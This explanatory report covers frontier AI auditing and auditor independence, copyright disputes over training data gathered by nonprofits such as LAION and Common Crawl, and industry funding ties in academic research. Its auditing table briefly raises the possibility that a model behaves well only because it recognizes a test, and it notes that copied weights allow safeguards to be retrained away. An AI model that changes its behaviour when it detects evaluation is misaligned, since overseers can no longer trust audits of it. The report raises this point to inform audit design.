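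A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them has the model and can usually retrain it to remove its safeguards. Access to weights is therefore riskier than access to a chatbot, but it also lets an auditor check more.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether the released product gives false or harmful answers | Abilities that the safeguards conceal |
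| Special versions, such as a model with fewer safeguards or with its reasoning visible | What someone could do with the model after defeating its safeguards | Whether the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model's internal processing fits its answers, and how easily someone could retrain it to cause harm | Whether employees follow the company's safety rules |
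| Training records, internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the company trained, tested and protected the model as it claims | Anything that the company withholds or employees lie about |

For example, to check a company's claim that only ten employees can copy its model's weights, an auditor would have to inspect the access controls and interview the staff who manage them. Prompting the company's chatbot, however many times, would not show whether the claim is true.

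*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. The paper recommends this level as the minimum for companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. The most advanced companies should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

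This kind of audit would cover models that a company uses internally but has not released, which the EU's AI Act may not apply to. It could also keep the most sensitive material away from most of the audit team. The paper suggests showing some documents to only a few auditors, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI tools summarize information that the company can't share directly.

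Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want automatic monitoring between full audits.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and more auditing would bring them more work. That is a reason to be careful with their claims about demand, but it doesn't weaken their point about access, since outsiders can't verify a company's internal practices from its public website.

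### Who counts as an independent auditor

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships with the companies they audit. People who move between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before working on the other side. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

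The DSA already has rules of this kind for a different sort of audit. Each year the largest platforms must pay an outside firm to check whether they comply with the Act. Each platform chooses its own firm, but the firm can't have sold it other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must not sell it any in the following 12. The firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

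The public can read these audits but may not learn much from them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the published documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet built an AI search tool to help people find the relevant passages.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators qualify mainly through competence. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to have independent outside evaluators test their most powerful models. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and suitable security, and must agree to protect confidential information. They don't have to work at a university or a nonprofit. The company selects them, and it can go without if it searches early, such as through a public call, and finds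 nobody qualified. This exception is understandable while good evaluators are scarce, but a company that doesn't want an evaluator has little reason to search hard.

The American commitments are vaguer. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether their safety controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord also calls for each company to have an internal team to check the controls and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

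On December 3 the White House announced that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The companies also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so the auditors may start before the standards they are supposed to check exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

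The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, an objection Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then review its own work, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter requirements would probably help her business, but her objection is correct. Under the accord, two companies could both truthfully say they had hired an auditor, even if one auditor had read internal records for months and the other had spent a week using the chatbot.

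### When companies choose their own partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. The project's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several security companies. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

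Limiting access made sense because a model that finds flaws in widely used software helps attackers as much as defenders, and defenders need time to fix those flaws. Apple and Microsoft can repair software on billions of devices, so giving them an hour of access may protect more people than giving a hobbyist an hour. Judging each researcher's conduct afterward would have been too late, because someone could use a flaw within hours of finding it.

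But the partners were there to secure software, not to audit Anthropic. Amazon and Google were also major investors in Anthropic, and several partners were its customers or suppliers. These ties would matter if the partners had to tell the public that Anthropic's model was unsafe, though they don't make the partners' security work worse. An independent critic of the company who maintained no important software had no obvious way to get access.

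OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individual security professionals verify their identity to use its models for work that safeguards might otherwise block. This helps people who have no connections at the company. It also has lighter requirements, so it suits moderately risky tools better than the most dangerous ones. In both programs, the company sets the rules and can change them.

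Meta's study of the 2020 US election shows how a company's control over data can limit the independence of even good research. The outside academics who worked on it took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their papers, but only Meta's employees could handle the raw data. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". He didn't consider it a model for future work, partly because the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Researchers applying under Article 40 also have trouble finding out what data exists, because the data catalogs are poor, but at least a regulator can overrule the platform.

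### Cost and delay

Vetting is expensive for honest applicants. A large university can pay a lawyer and a security specialist to prepare an application, but a small department may give up. GESIS and other organizations now advise applicants, which spreads some of the cost, and regulators could reduce it further by accepting one security plan for several projects. Auditing can also be expensive for companies. Desai warns that smaller developers might not be able to afford an expensive process and suggests matching the requirements to the risk.

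Delay is harder to excuse, because the findings may come too late to be useful. A study of how a platform treats election news has little value if the data arrives a year after the vote. Supporters can reply that the first applications are always the slowest, since regulators are still writing guidance and learning what data the platforms hold. Approvals should then speed up soon, but if they don't, researchers will have waited years for a legal right they can rarely use.

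Automatic approval after a deadline would end delays for applicants but expose people's private data whenever a regulator fell behind. Vetting only the projects that need it would be better. A researcher who wants public posts can use Article 40(12) and start sooner, and regulators can spend their time on requests for individual browsing histories. AI companies could similarly let anyone test an ordinary chatbot but check people who want the model's weights.

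### The gatekeeper's bias

Platforms told the EU that their data was too sensitive to entrust to researchers, but Weller noted that they regularly sell such data to customers. A company that chooses its own researchers can use the same argument to reject anyone likely to embarrass it.

Giving the decision to a regulator removes this conflict but may create another. Ireland's regulator makes the final decision on most platform requests, and the country's economy depends heavily on the technology companies based there. A regulator may also avoid approving research that would anger its own government. The DSA limits these risks by listing the conditions for approval and letting a researcher's home regulator assess the application first. The Irish regulator must explain a refusal, and the researcher can challenge it in court. These protections would be more effective if regulators published how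 many applications they refused and why.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An auditor who needs a client to renew its contract has a reason to write a friendly report. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

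Auditors also need a good reputation, up to a point, because nobody has a reason to pay for an opinion that the public ignores. But that need doesn't guarantee reliable audits, since Andersen had been one of the most respected firms in the world.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that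 a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The researchers made several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI company. But AI companies could copy the design fairly closely by paying into a common fund. An independent body would use the fund to hire auditors, assign them to companies and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. The main obstacle is probably that few people are qualified, and many of them have already worked for the companies they would audit. The accord does not set up such a body, so for now each of the six companies will choose its own auditor.

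## Do companies obtain the benefit through nonprofits?

An AI company can get training data from collections that universities and nonprofits have published, some of which they built under research exemptions that the company could not have relied on. Critics call this data laundering. Companies clearly save the cost of finding, sorting and labeling the material, but it is much less clear that they also gain legal protection.

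### How stock videos reached Meta

The accusation of data laundering spread after September 2022, when Meta announced Make-A-Video, a system that turned written descriptions into short videos. Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, examined its training data and published his findings on his blog. One source was WebVid-10M, a set of more than ten million captioned clips that researchers at the University of Oxford had gathered from Shutterstock, which sells stock photos and videos. The clips were previews with Shutterstock's watermark.

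The Oxford researchers copied the clips under the UK's exception for non-commercial research, as they said in their paper. They then published a list of links and captions so that others could build on their work. Meta obtained the clips and trained a model on them. It could then use the model, or what its engineers had learned from it, in commercial products that might compete with the videos Shutterstock sells.

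Baio argued that this had become standard practice and that it shielded companies from accountability, because academics and nonprofits collected the data. His account shows where the data came from, but not that Meta broke the law. Make-A-Video was still a research project when he wrote, and for any copying in the United States, Meta could argue fair use regardless of what the Oxford researchers had relied on.

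Shutterstock did have something to lose, however. In January 2023 it announced a deal to supply Meta with material for training AI, so Meta was evidently willing to pay for at least some data of this kind.

### Which company ties matter in EU law

A company can control or fund the nonprofit that builds a dataset, employ some of the people who do the work, or download the result. Under the EU's test of decisive influence and preferential access, only control is likely to disqualify the nonprofit from the research exception.

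| Company's tie to the nonprofit | Example | Effect on the nonprofit's research exception |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The company appoints most of the board | Lost if the company also gets preferential access to the results |
| Funding | The company pays for computing | None, unless the money brings decisive influence and the company also gets preferential access |
| Shared staff | Some of the nonprofit's members work for the company | None, with the same qualification |
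| Use of an open release | The company downloads a public dataset | None |

The rule works well against a sponsor that wants to keep the results to itself, such as a drug company that pays for a clinical study. But a company can gain nearly as much from a training dataset that everyone can download as from one that only it can use. It could pay for the computers, lend the nonprofit two engineers and wait for the dataset to be published, and the nonprofit would probably keep the exception.

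A stricter rule would have serious drawbacks. If company money were enough to disqualify an organisation, many university departments would lose the exception. If later commercial use were enough, no research organisation could safely publish a dataset, because its exception would depend on what strangers did with the files. Open datasets also help a company's critics. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues searched an early dataset from the German nonprofit LAION, which they could not have done with a company's private collection, and found pornography and racist and sexist descriptions.

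### The photograph in LAION's dataset

LAION is also the defendant in the main court case on this question. It is a registered association, and one of its founders, Christoph Schuhmann, was a high school teacher in Hamburg. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, helped pay for the computing for LAION's largest dataset. Stable Diffusion was then trained on parts of that dataset.

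CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a picture industry association's English version of a court press release, explains how LAION built the dataset. LAION started with an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and discarded the poor matches. The finished dataset contains the addresses and descriptions of the remaining 5.85 billion images but not the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them again.

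In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of a photograph by the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke from an agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". When Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures, its lawyers replied that it stored none and demanded nearly €900 from him for making an unjustified claim. He sued for an injunction.

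The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on September 27, 2024. *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), a note in a Dutch legal journal, calls this the first European judgment on the directive's mining exceptions. The court found that LAION had copied the photograph but that Germany's version of Article 3 allowed the copying. Kneschke appealed, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him on December 10, 2025.

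### Why LAION's company ties did not defeat the exemption

Both courts counted LAION's caption checking as research, which was the first difficulty for Kneschke. This was not obvious, since a list of links isn't a scientific finding, but the Regional Court thought it was enough that the dataset was a step toward later knowledge. The appeal court described LAION's work as a methodical, verifiable process that belonged to applied research.

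Funding didn't change the result because the test in German law, as in the directive, is influence and access. Kneschke had not shown that Stability AI or any other company had decisive influence over LAION or had received the dataset on better terms than the public. He also pointed out that some of LAION's members worked for AI companies. The Regional Court replied that these jobs did not make the employers' business part of LAION's.

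That seems right for a volunteer with a day job at a software company. It would be less convincing if a company paid several employees to work full time on the dataset and told them what to collect. The court had no evidence of such an arrangement. An outsider such as a photographer would struggle to get any, because she can read LAION's statutes but has no right to see its sponsors' emails.

Later commercial use didn't matter either, because LAION gave the dataset away. The appeal court considered open-source results inherently available to everyone, including commercial providers. *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes LAION as a non-commercial association that can rely on the "broad and unrestricted" exception for scientific mining.

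Both courts also found that the copying did not unreasonably harm Kneschke's interests. LAION had used his picture only to check a caption. The Regional Court recognized that AI-generated images might one day compete with his, but it did not think this possibility made the earlier copying unlawful. The law thus treats the nonprofit's copying separately from a company's use of the dataset, so if a generator trained on it takes Kneschke's customers, he has to complain about the generator rather than LAION's copying.

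### How the two courts differed on the opt-out

Under Article 3, LAION could ignore the agency's ban on bots, so the Regional Court didn't have to decide whether the ban was a valid opt-out. The court still suggested that an opt-out written in ordinary language could be machine-readable, since software can now interpret it.

The appeal court reached the opposite conclusion because Kneschke had not shown that software could read such a reservation in the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copy. The court therefore held that LAION could also rely on the general mining exception, as the law firm CMS explains in *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*.

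This second ground weakens the laundering charge in LAION's case, because companies can also use the general exception. On the appeal court's reasoning, Stability AI could have downloaded the same preview in 2021, checked the caption and built the same dataset itself, without a nonprofit.

The reasoning may not help a company that copies pictures today. Current models can easily read a website's terms, so a court might now treat the agency's ban as machine-readable. A company would then have to obey the ban while LAION could still ignore it, which would make the nonprofit's status much more valuable.

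### The appeal to Germany's highest civil court

heise's *AI Training* reports that the appeal court expressly allowed a further appeal because the questions were of fundamental importance. Kneschke confirmed within two weeks that he would appeal, according to Preiss (2025) in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*.

*Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, describes the Federal Court of Justice's hearing of the case on September 3, 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the case concerned only the making of the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained AI on it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined data, because mining requires analyzing large amounts of data and LAION compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example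 of mining.

Kneschke's argument seems weak. LAION repeated the comparison billions of times, and the directive defines mining by the aim of generating information, not by how many files the software opens at once. If the judges accepted the argument, LAION would lose both exceptions, so its status as a research organisation would no longer help.

As of December 5, 2026, the court had not ruled. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the news site Zeitgeistish, gives December 17 as the date of the decision. The decision may not end the case, because Koch said the court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice.

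### The company needs its own legal basis

The best reply to the laundering charge is that an exemption protects only whoever copies under it. LAION's right to download Kneschke's photograph does not give Stability AI the right to download it. If Stability AI trains on the photograph, it makes its own copies and needs its own exception, license or defense.

EU law supports this reply. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he treats training and the stages before it as involving acts of reproduction. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the general mining exception usually permits these acts. He also advised the judges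 not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. His opinion doesn't bind them, and he warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional.

If the court eventually agrees with him, companies in the EU will rarely need to rely on a nonprofit's exemption, and then only to get around the opt-out.

The US Copyright Office also looked at each use separately in its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training. It found that both compiling a dataset and training a model on it involve copying. It judged whether a use is commercial by the use's purpose, not just by whether the user is a nonprofit. The Office thought noncommercial research was likely to be fair use if the resulting system did not reproduce the works in its output. It thought companies went beyond established fair use if they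 copied vast numbers of works to produce competing content, especially if they obtained the works illegally. A nonprofit's collecting could therefore be lawful even if a company's training on the same files was not. The report doesn't bind judges, and two were friendlier to AI companies in June 2025, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

*Bartz* nevertheless shows that a company must defend its own copies even if it got them through an intermediary. Some of Anthropic's books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. An independent programmer had compiled it, and the volunteer research group EleutherAI had included it in a public dataset. The judge examined what Anthropic itself had downloaded and kept. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over books from two other pirate collections.

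Commissioning data from someone else may not protect a company. In the *Ross* case, a contractor wrote the memos that Ross used for training, and Ross still lost. A nonprofit that builds a dataset for its own research isn't a contractor, but a company that ordered the dataset and specified its contents would have trouble showing that the nonprofit wasn't acting as one.

### How DataComp-LM relabeled the web

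The reply assumes that a company knows it needs permission. Atkinson, the former in-house lawyer at the nonprofit Ai2, argues that dataset labels can hide that need. His main example is DataComp-LM, a project to find better ways of selecting text for training language models. Its collection has 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) extracted from web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had copied.

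According to Atkinson, the researchers released the material under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit the source. But the writers of those web pages had not agreed to that license. Atkinson adds that many, if not all, of the institutions involved later used the dataset to train and release models.

The researchers may have meant to license only their own selection and arrangement of the text. They can't license rights that belong to someone else, so a novelist whose book is in the collection keeps her copyright. But an engineer at a start-up who sees the label "CC-BY-4.0" may reasonably think that lawyers have already cleared the text for use. The label therefore makes the start-up more likely to copy the novel, though it provides no defense for doing so.

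The project also shows how hard it can be to separate nonprofits from companies. Its researchers came from universities such as Stanford and Washington, from Ai2 and LAION, and from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. Companies' own employees helped make the data, so those companies did not have to wait for academics to hand it over. Since everyone could download the result, the collaboration would not necessarily fail the EU's test.

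Atkinson has a similar complaint about ODC-BY, a license that Ai2 uses for its datasets. The license covers the database as a whole and includes a notice that other people may own rights in the contents. He thinks few users check. A wider audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT, Harvard and elsewhere, supports his concern about labels. The group found that dataset hosting sites omitted the license more than 70 percent of the time and had error rates above 50 percent.

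He also blames Hugging Face, which hosts many such datasets and can sell other services to people who download them. He says it makes no effort to have users correct wrong licenses. A host couldn't check who owns every page in a dataset this size, but it could flag a license that plainly doesn't match the source.

Atkinson admits that the comparison with money laundering is imperfect. Money launderers deliberately hide where their money came from, but people who repackage data may obscure its origin by accident. He knows these practices unusually well from his experience at Ai2, but he can't know from that experience what everyone at other institutions intended.

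### Common Crawl and its donors

The web pages in DataComp-LM and the image links in LAION's dataset both came from Common Crawl, an American nonprofit founded in 2007. On its website, Common Crawl says it holds more than 300 billion pages, adds three to five billion a month, and offers them free to anyone. More than 10,000 research papers cite it, and AI companies also use it to train language models.

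In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archive contained large numbers of articles from news sites that charge readers. Many of these sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then run a script that hides it from people who haven't paid. The crawler doesn't run the script, so it saves the full text.

Reisner also accused the foundation of misleading publishers. Several had asked it to remove their articles, and it had told some of them that removal was under way. But he found that the articles were still there and the archive's content files did not seem to have changed since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website gave the false impression that the archive held no pages from some of these publishers. Rich Skrenta, the foundation's executive director, told him that the file format was not designed to allow deletion.

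The foundation denied lying to publishers. It said its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, identifies itself, obeys robots.txt, and does not log in to websites or try to evade access restrictions. This reply is compatible with Reisner's account of the paywalls, since a crawler can receive a full article without logging in or evading restrictions. But it doesn't explain the search results, and a publisher whose articles remain in the archive has good reason to be dissatisfied.

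For about 15 years, nearly all of Common Crawl's money came from the family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz. Then in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000, according to *The Atlantic*. These sums are small for the companies and far less than licensing the world's news would cost. The donations raise a fair question about whether they influence Common Crawl. But its archive had been free to companies long before then, so the money does not explain why they have access.

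In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group for US publishers, threatened Common Crawl with legal action, according to *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026). Its cease and desist letter demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' sites and remove protected material.

Unlike LAION, Common Crawl relies on fair use, which is open to companies too, rather than on an exemption for nonprofits. Its charitable status exempts it from income tax but gives it no copyright exemption. It also can't use the American mining exemption, because it isn't a university. Common Crawl would have the same defense if Congress removed every status test from copyright law. The dispute is therefore good evidence that companies benefit from a nonprofit's copying, but it isn't evidence that a research exemption made this possible.

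Being a nonprofit may still have helped Common Crawl. Atkinson notes that many websites blocked OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's, perhaps because few people had heard of the foundation or because it emphasized research. A company could then truthfully say that its own crawler obeyed robots.txt and get the same pages from Common Crawl's archive. This has become harder as publishers have learned about the foundation. By late 2025, according to *The Atlantic*, more of the thousand most popular websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler than blocked any other. But blocking the crawler does not remove the pages it has already saved.

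### When an opt-out gets lost

The same thing can happen to opt-outs in the EU. Suppose the university with the million photographs ignores photographers' reservations, as Article 3 allows, and publishes a list of links and descriptions. A company that trains on the pictures must honor the reservations, but the list doesn't include them. The company has to check each website itself, and photographers can't easily find out whether it did.

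The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes no guidance on how companies should check for opt-outs when they copy from a public dataset. Companies that sign the code promise to respect opt-outs when they crawl the web themselves or have someone crawl it for them. A draft from March 2025 would also have had them make reasonable efforts to find out whether scraping done by others complied with opt-outs, but the final version, published that July, dropped this measure.

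The AI Act gives photographers some help by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. In its template for this summary, the Commission asks developers to name the large public datasets they used. A photographer who finds her picture in one of those datasets would have reason to suspect that the developer trained on it. This works better for public datasets than for data a company scrapes in secret, so in this respect she is better off when the company gets its data through a nonprofit.

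### When the company trains in another country

A company's duty to justify its own copying does little to help a photographer if no nearby court can enforce it. Copyright law is mostly national, and a dataset published in Germany can be on a computer in the United States within hours.

Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial in 2025, it dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK, so Stability AI did not have to prove that its copying was lawful.

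In July 2026 a Munich court went much further in a case that GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for musicians, brought against the American music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court decided it could rule on copying in the United States, applied American fair use law and found against Suno. The judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a music generator, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

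Photographers may not be able to follow GEMA's example, because the court based its power to hear the case on German law about organizations that collect royalties. Suno had also scraped the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions, which made its defense harder. A company that downloads unrestricted pictures from a list of links would be in a stronger position.

### When the nonprofit publishes a finished model

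The reply is weakest when a nonprofit or university publishes a trained model instead of a dataset. A company can build a product on the model without downloading any photographs, so it may not make any copies that it has to justify.

This is close to what happened with Stable Diffusion. Baio pointed out that many people credited the model to Stability AI, although a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich had developed it with computing that the company donated. Stability AI was heavily involved in the training, but companies can also build products with models they had no part in training, such as Ai2's language models, which are published under a license that allows commercial use.

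Whether the company then needs permission may depend on whether the model contains copies of the works. The Munich court held that Suno's model did, because people could extract the original songs from it. The court compared the model to an MP3, which also stores music in an altered form. The London court had decided in Getty's case that Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the photographs.

Under the Munich view, a company that distributes a university's model also distributes any works the model has memorized, and the university's research exemption doesn't protect the company. This would help a songwriter whose lyrics the model can repeat, but it would do little for a photographer whose picture only slightly improved the model's representation of doctors, because her picture can't be extracted from the model.

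## Does institutional status show that research is independent?

Nonprofits and universities differ from companies, because a nonprofit can't pay its profits to owners and a university normally lets its professors publish what they find. But a professor may still depend on a company for grants, computing or data, and her employer's legal status doesn't show whether she does. If many academics have such ties, an exemption based on institutional status favors research that may be less independent than it looks.

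### How many academics have company ties

In the best-known count, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for mentions of money or jobs from 14 technology companies. Of the 149 who had published enough information, 77 (52 percent) had received research funding or awards from at least one of the companies. Adding graduate fellowships and past jobs, including internships, raised the share to 84 percent. Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 32 of 33 had some tie.

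These percentages are probably too high. One award on a website is enough to count a professor as funded, but only a complete CV can show that a professor never took company money, so many of the professors with too little information probably have no ties. If none of them had any, the shares would fall to 29 percent for direct funding and 47 percent for ties of any kind. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) presents the result as true of the "large majority" of academic computer scientists, but the study covered only four elite universities. An internship from decades ago is also weak evidence of influence today.

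Three later studies looked at papers instead of careers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the funding acknowledged in papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked for language-processing papers with company employees among their authors. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public records for industry ties that authors may not have mentioned.

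| Study | Papers | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 from ten AI conferences | The paper acknowledged company funding | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing | At least one author listed a company affiliation | 28% overall, more than a third in 2024 |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media, from leading journals | An author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft | 49% |

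The results differ partly because the studies use different definitions. Acknowledgments often leave out consulting fees and free computing, so 9 percent is a minimum. Even so, public bodies and nonprofits funded about five times as many of the AI conference papers as companies did. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company author as a conflict of interest. That is a strict standard, since having a co-author at Google doesn't necessarily bias a professor. But fewer than 3 percent of the papers had only company authors, so most of the company-linked research also involved universities or other institutions.

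Joint appointments seem to be rarer. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of 22 million scientific articles in which fewer than 5 percent of authors with several affiliations combined a university with a company. Even a few joint appointments can matter a great deal if the people are senior. The Vector Institute, a nonprofit AI center in Toronto, received about a third of its money from industry when Abdalla and Abdalla wrote, and its faculty had included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Such an institute could probably pass the EU's test for a research organisation, as long as no single company had decisive influence over it.

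Readers often can't see these ties. In the social media study, 49 percent of papers had a tie, but only 20 percent showed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the journal's rules arguably required them to report. Academic editors with recent company ties handled about a third of the papers for which the researchers could identify an editor, and none of those papers mentioned the editor's ties.

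The researchers defined industry ties broadly, so money from Google counts even if the paper is about the platform X. But their search of public records missed many ties. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that the records had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Such ties are common, and the researchers disclosed some of their own. One had worked on a $50,000 Meta grant, and a center to which two of them belonged had received money from Microsoft.

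### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding changes findings, because many trials address the same question and most name their sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drug and device studies, found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's product worked. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality.

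The sponsored studies didn't look worse on the usual checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). So a careful outsider could read a sponsored study and find nothing wrong.

A simple comparison can't show that the money caused the difference, because companies may choose to test the drugs most likely to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, largely solved this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker was involved.

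Most of the effect came from selective publication. Companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice.

Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker paid for the trial, or if an author worked for the maker or declared a tie to it. A professor's trial could therefore count as sponsored even though a university ran it. This is a problem for status tests, which would treat the professor as independent.

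Shared funding may make research a little more independent. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that among the most cited recent trials with company funding, 92 percent of those funded only by companies favored the sponsor, compared with 80 percent of those that also had other funders. But companies may pay the whole cost when they are most confident in a drug, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the money from the choice of drug.

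### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

The drug results probably apply best when a company pays for tests of its own AI product. The company can run several tests and publish the most flattering one, and AI research has no widely used equivalent of a drug trial register. The drug results apply less well to a new training method or a public dataset, because other researchers can often try those themselves.

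Nobody seems to have done a study like Oostrom's on AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, flags studies funded by vendors and relies on independent work where possible. One of the flagged studies, by GitHub, found that programmers finished a task about 56 percent faster with its Copilot assistant. In 2025 the nonprofit METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time. The two studies involved different programmers, tools and tasks, so the gap between their results may not be due to sponsorship. The review also describes GitHub's studies as methodologically rigorous.

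Social media research suggests how a company could influence results without faking anything. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta researchers used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. A study of the 2020 election by Meta and academics used a stricter one. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, a result that passed the usual threshold but not the stricter one. The stricter threshold was better practice because the researchers were examining many outcomes at once. The worry is that a company might apply strict tests to harms and lenient ones to benefits.

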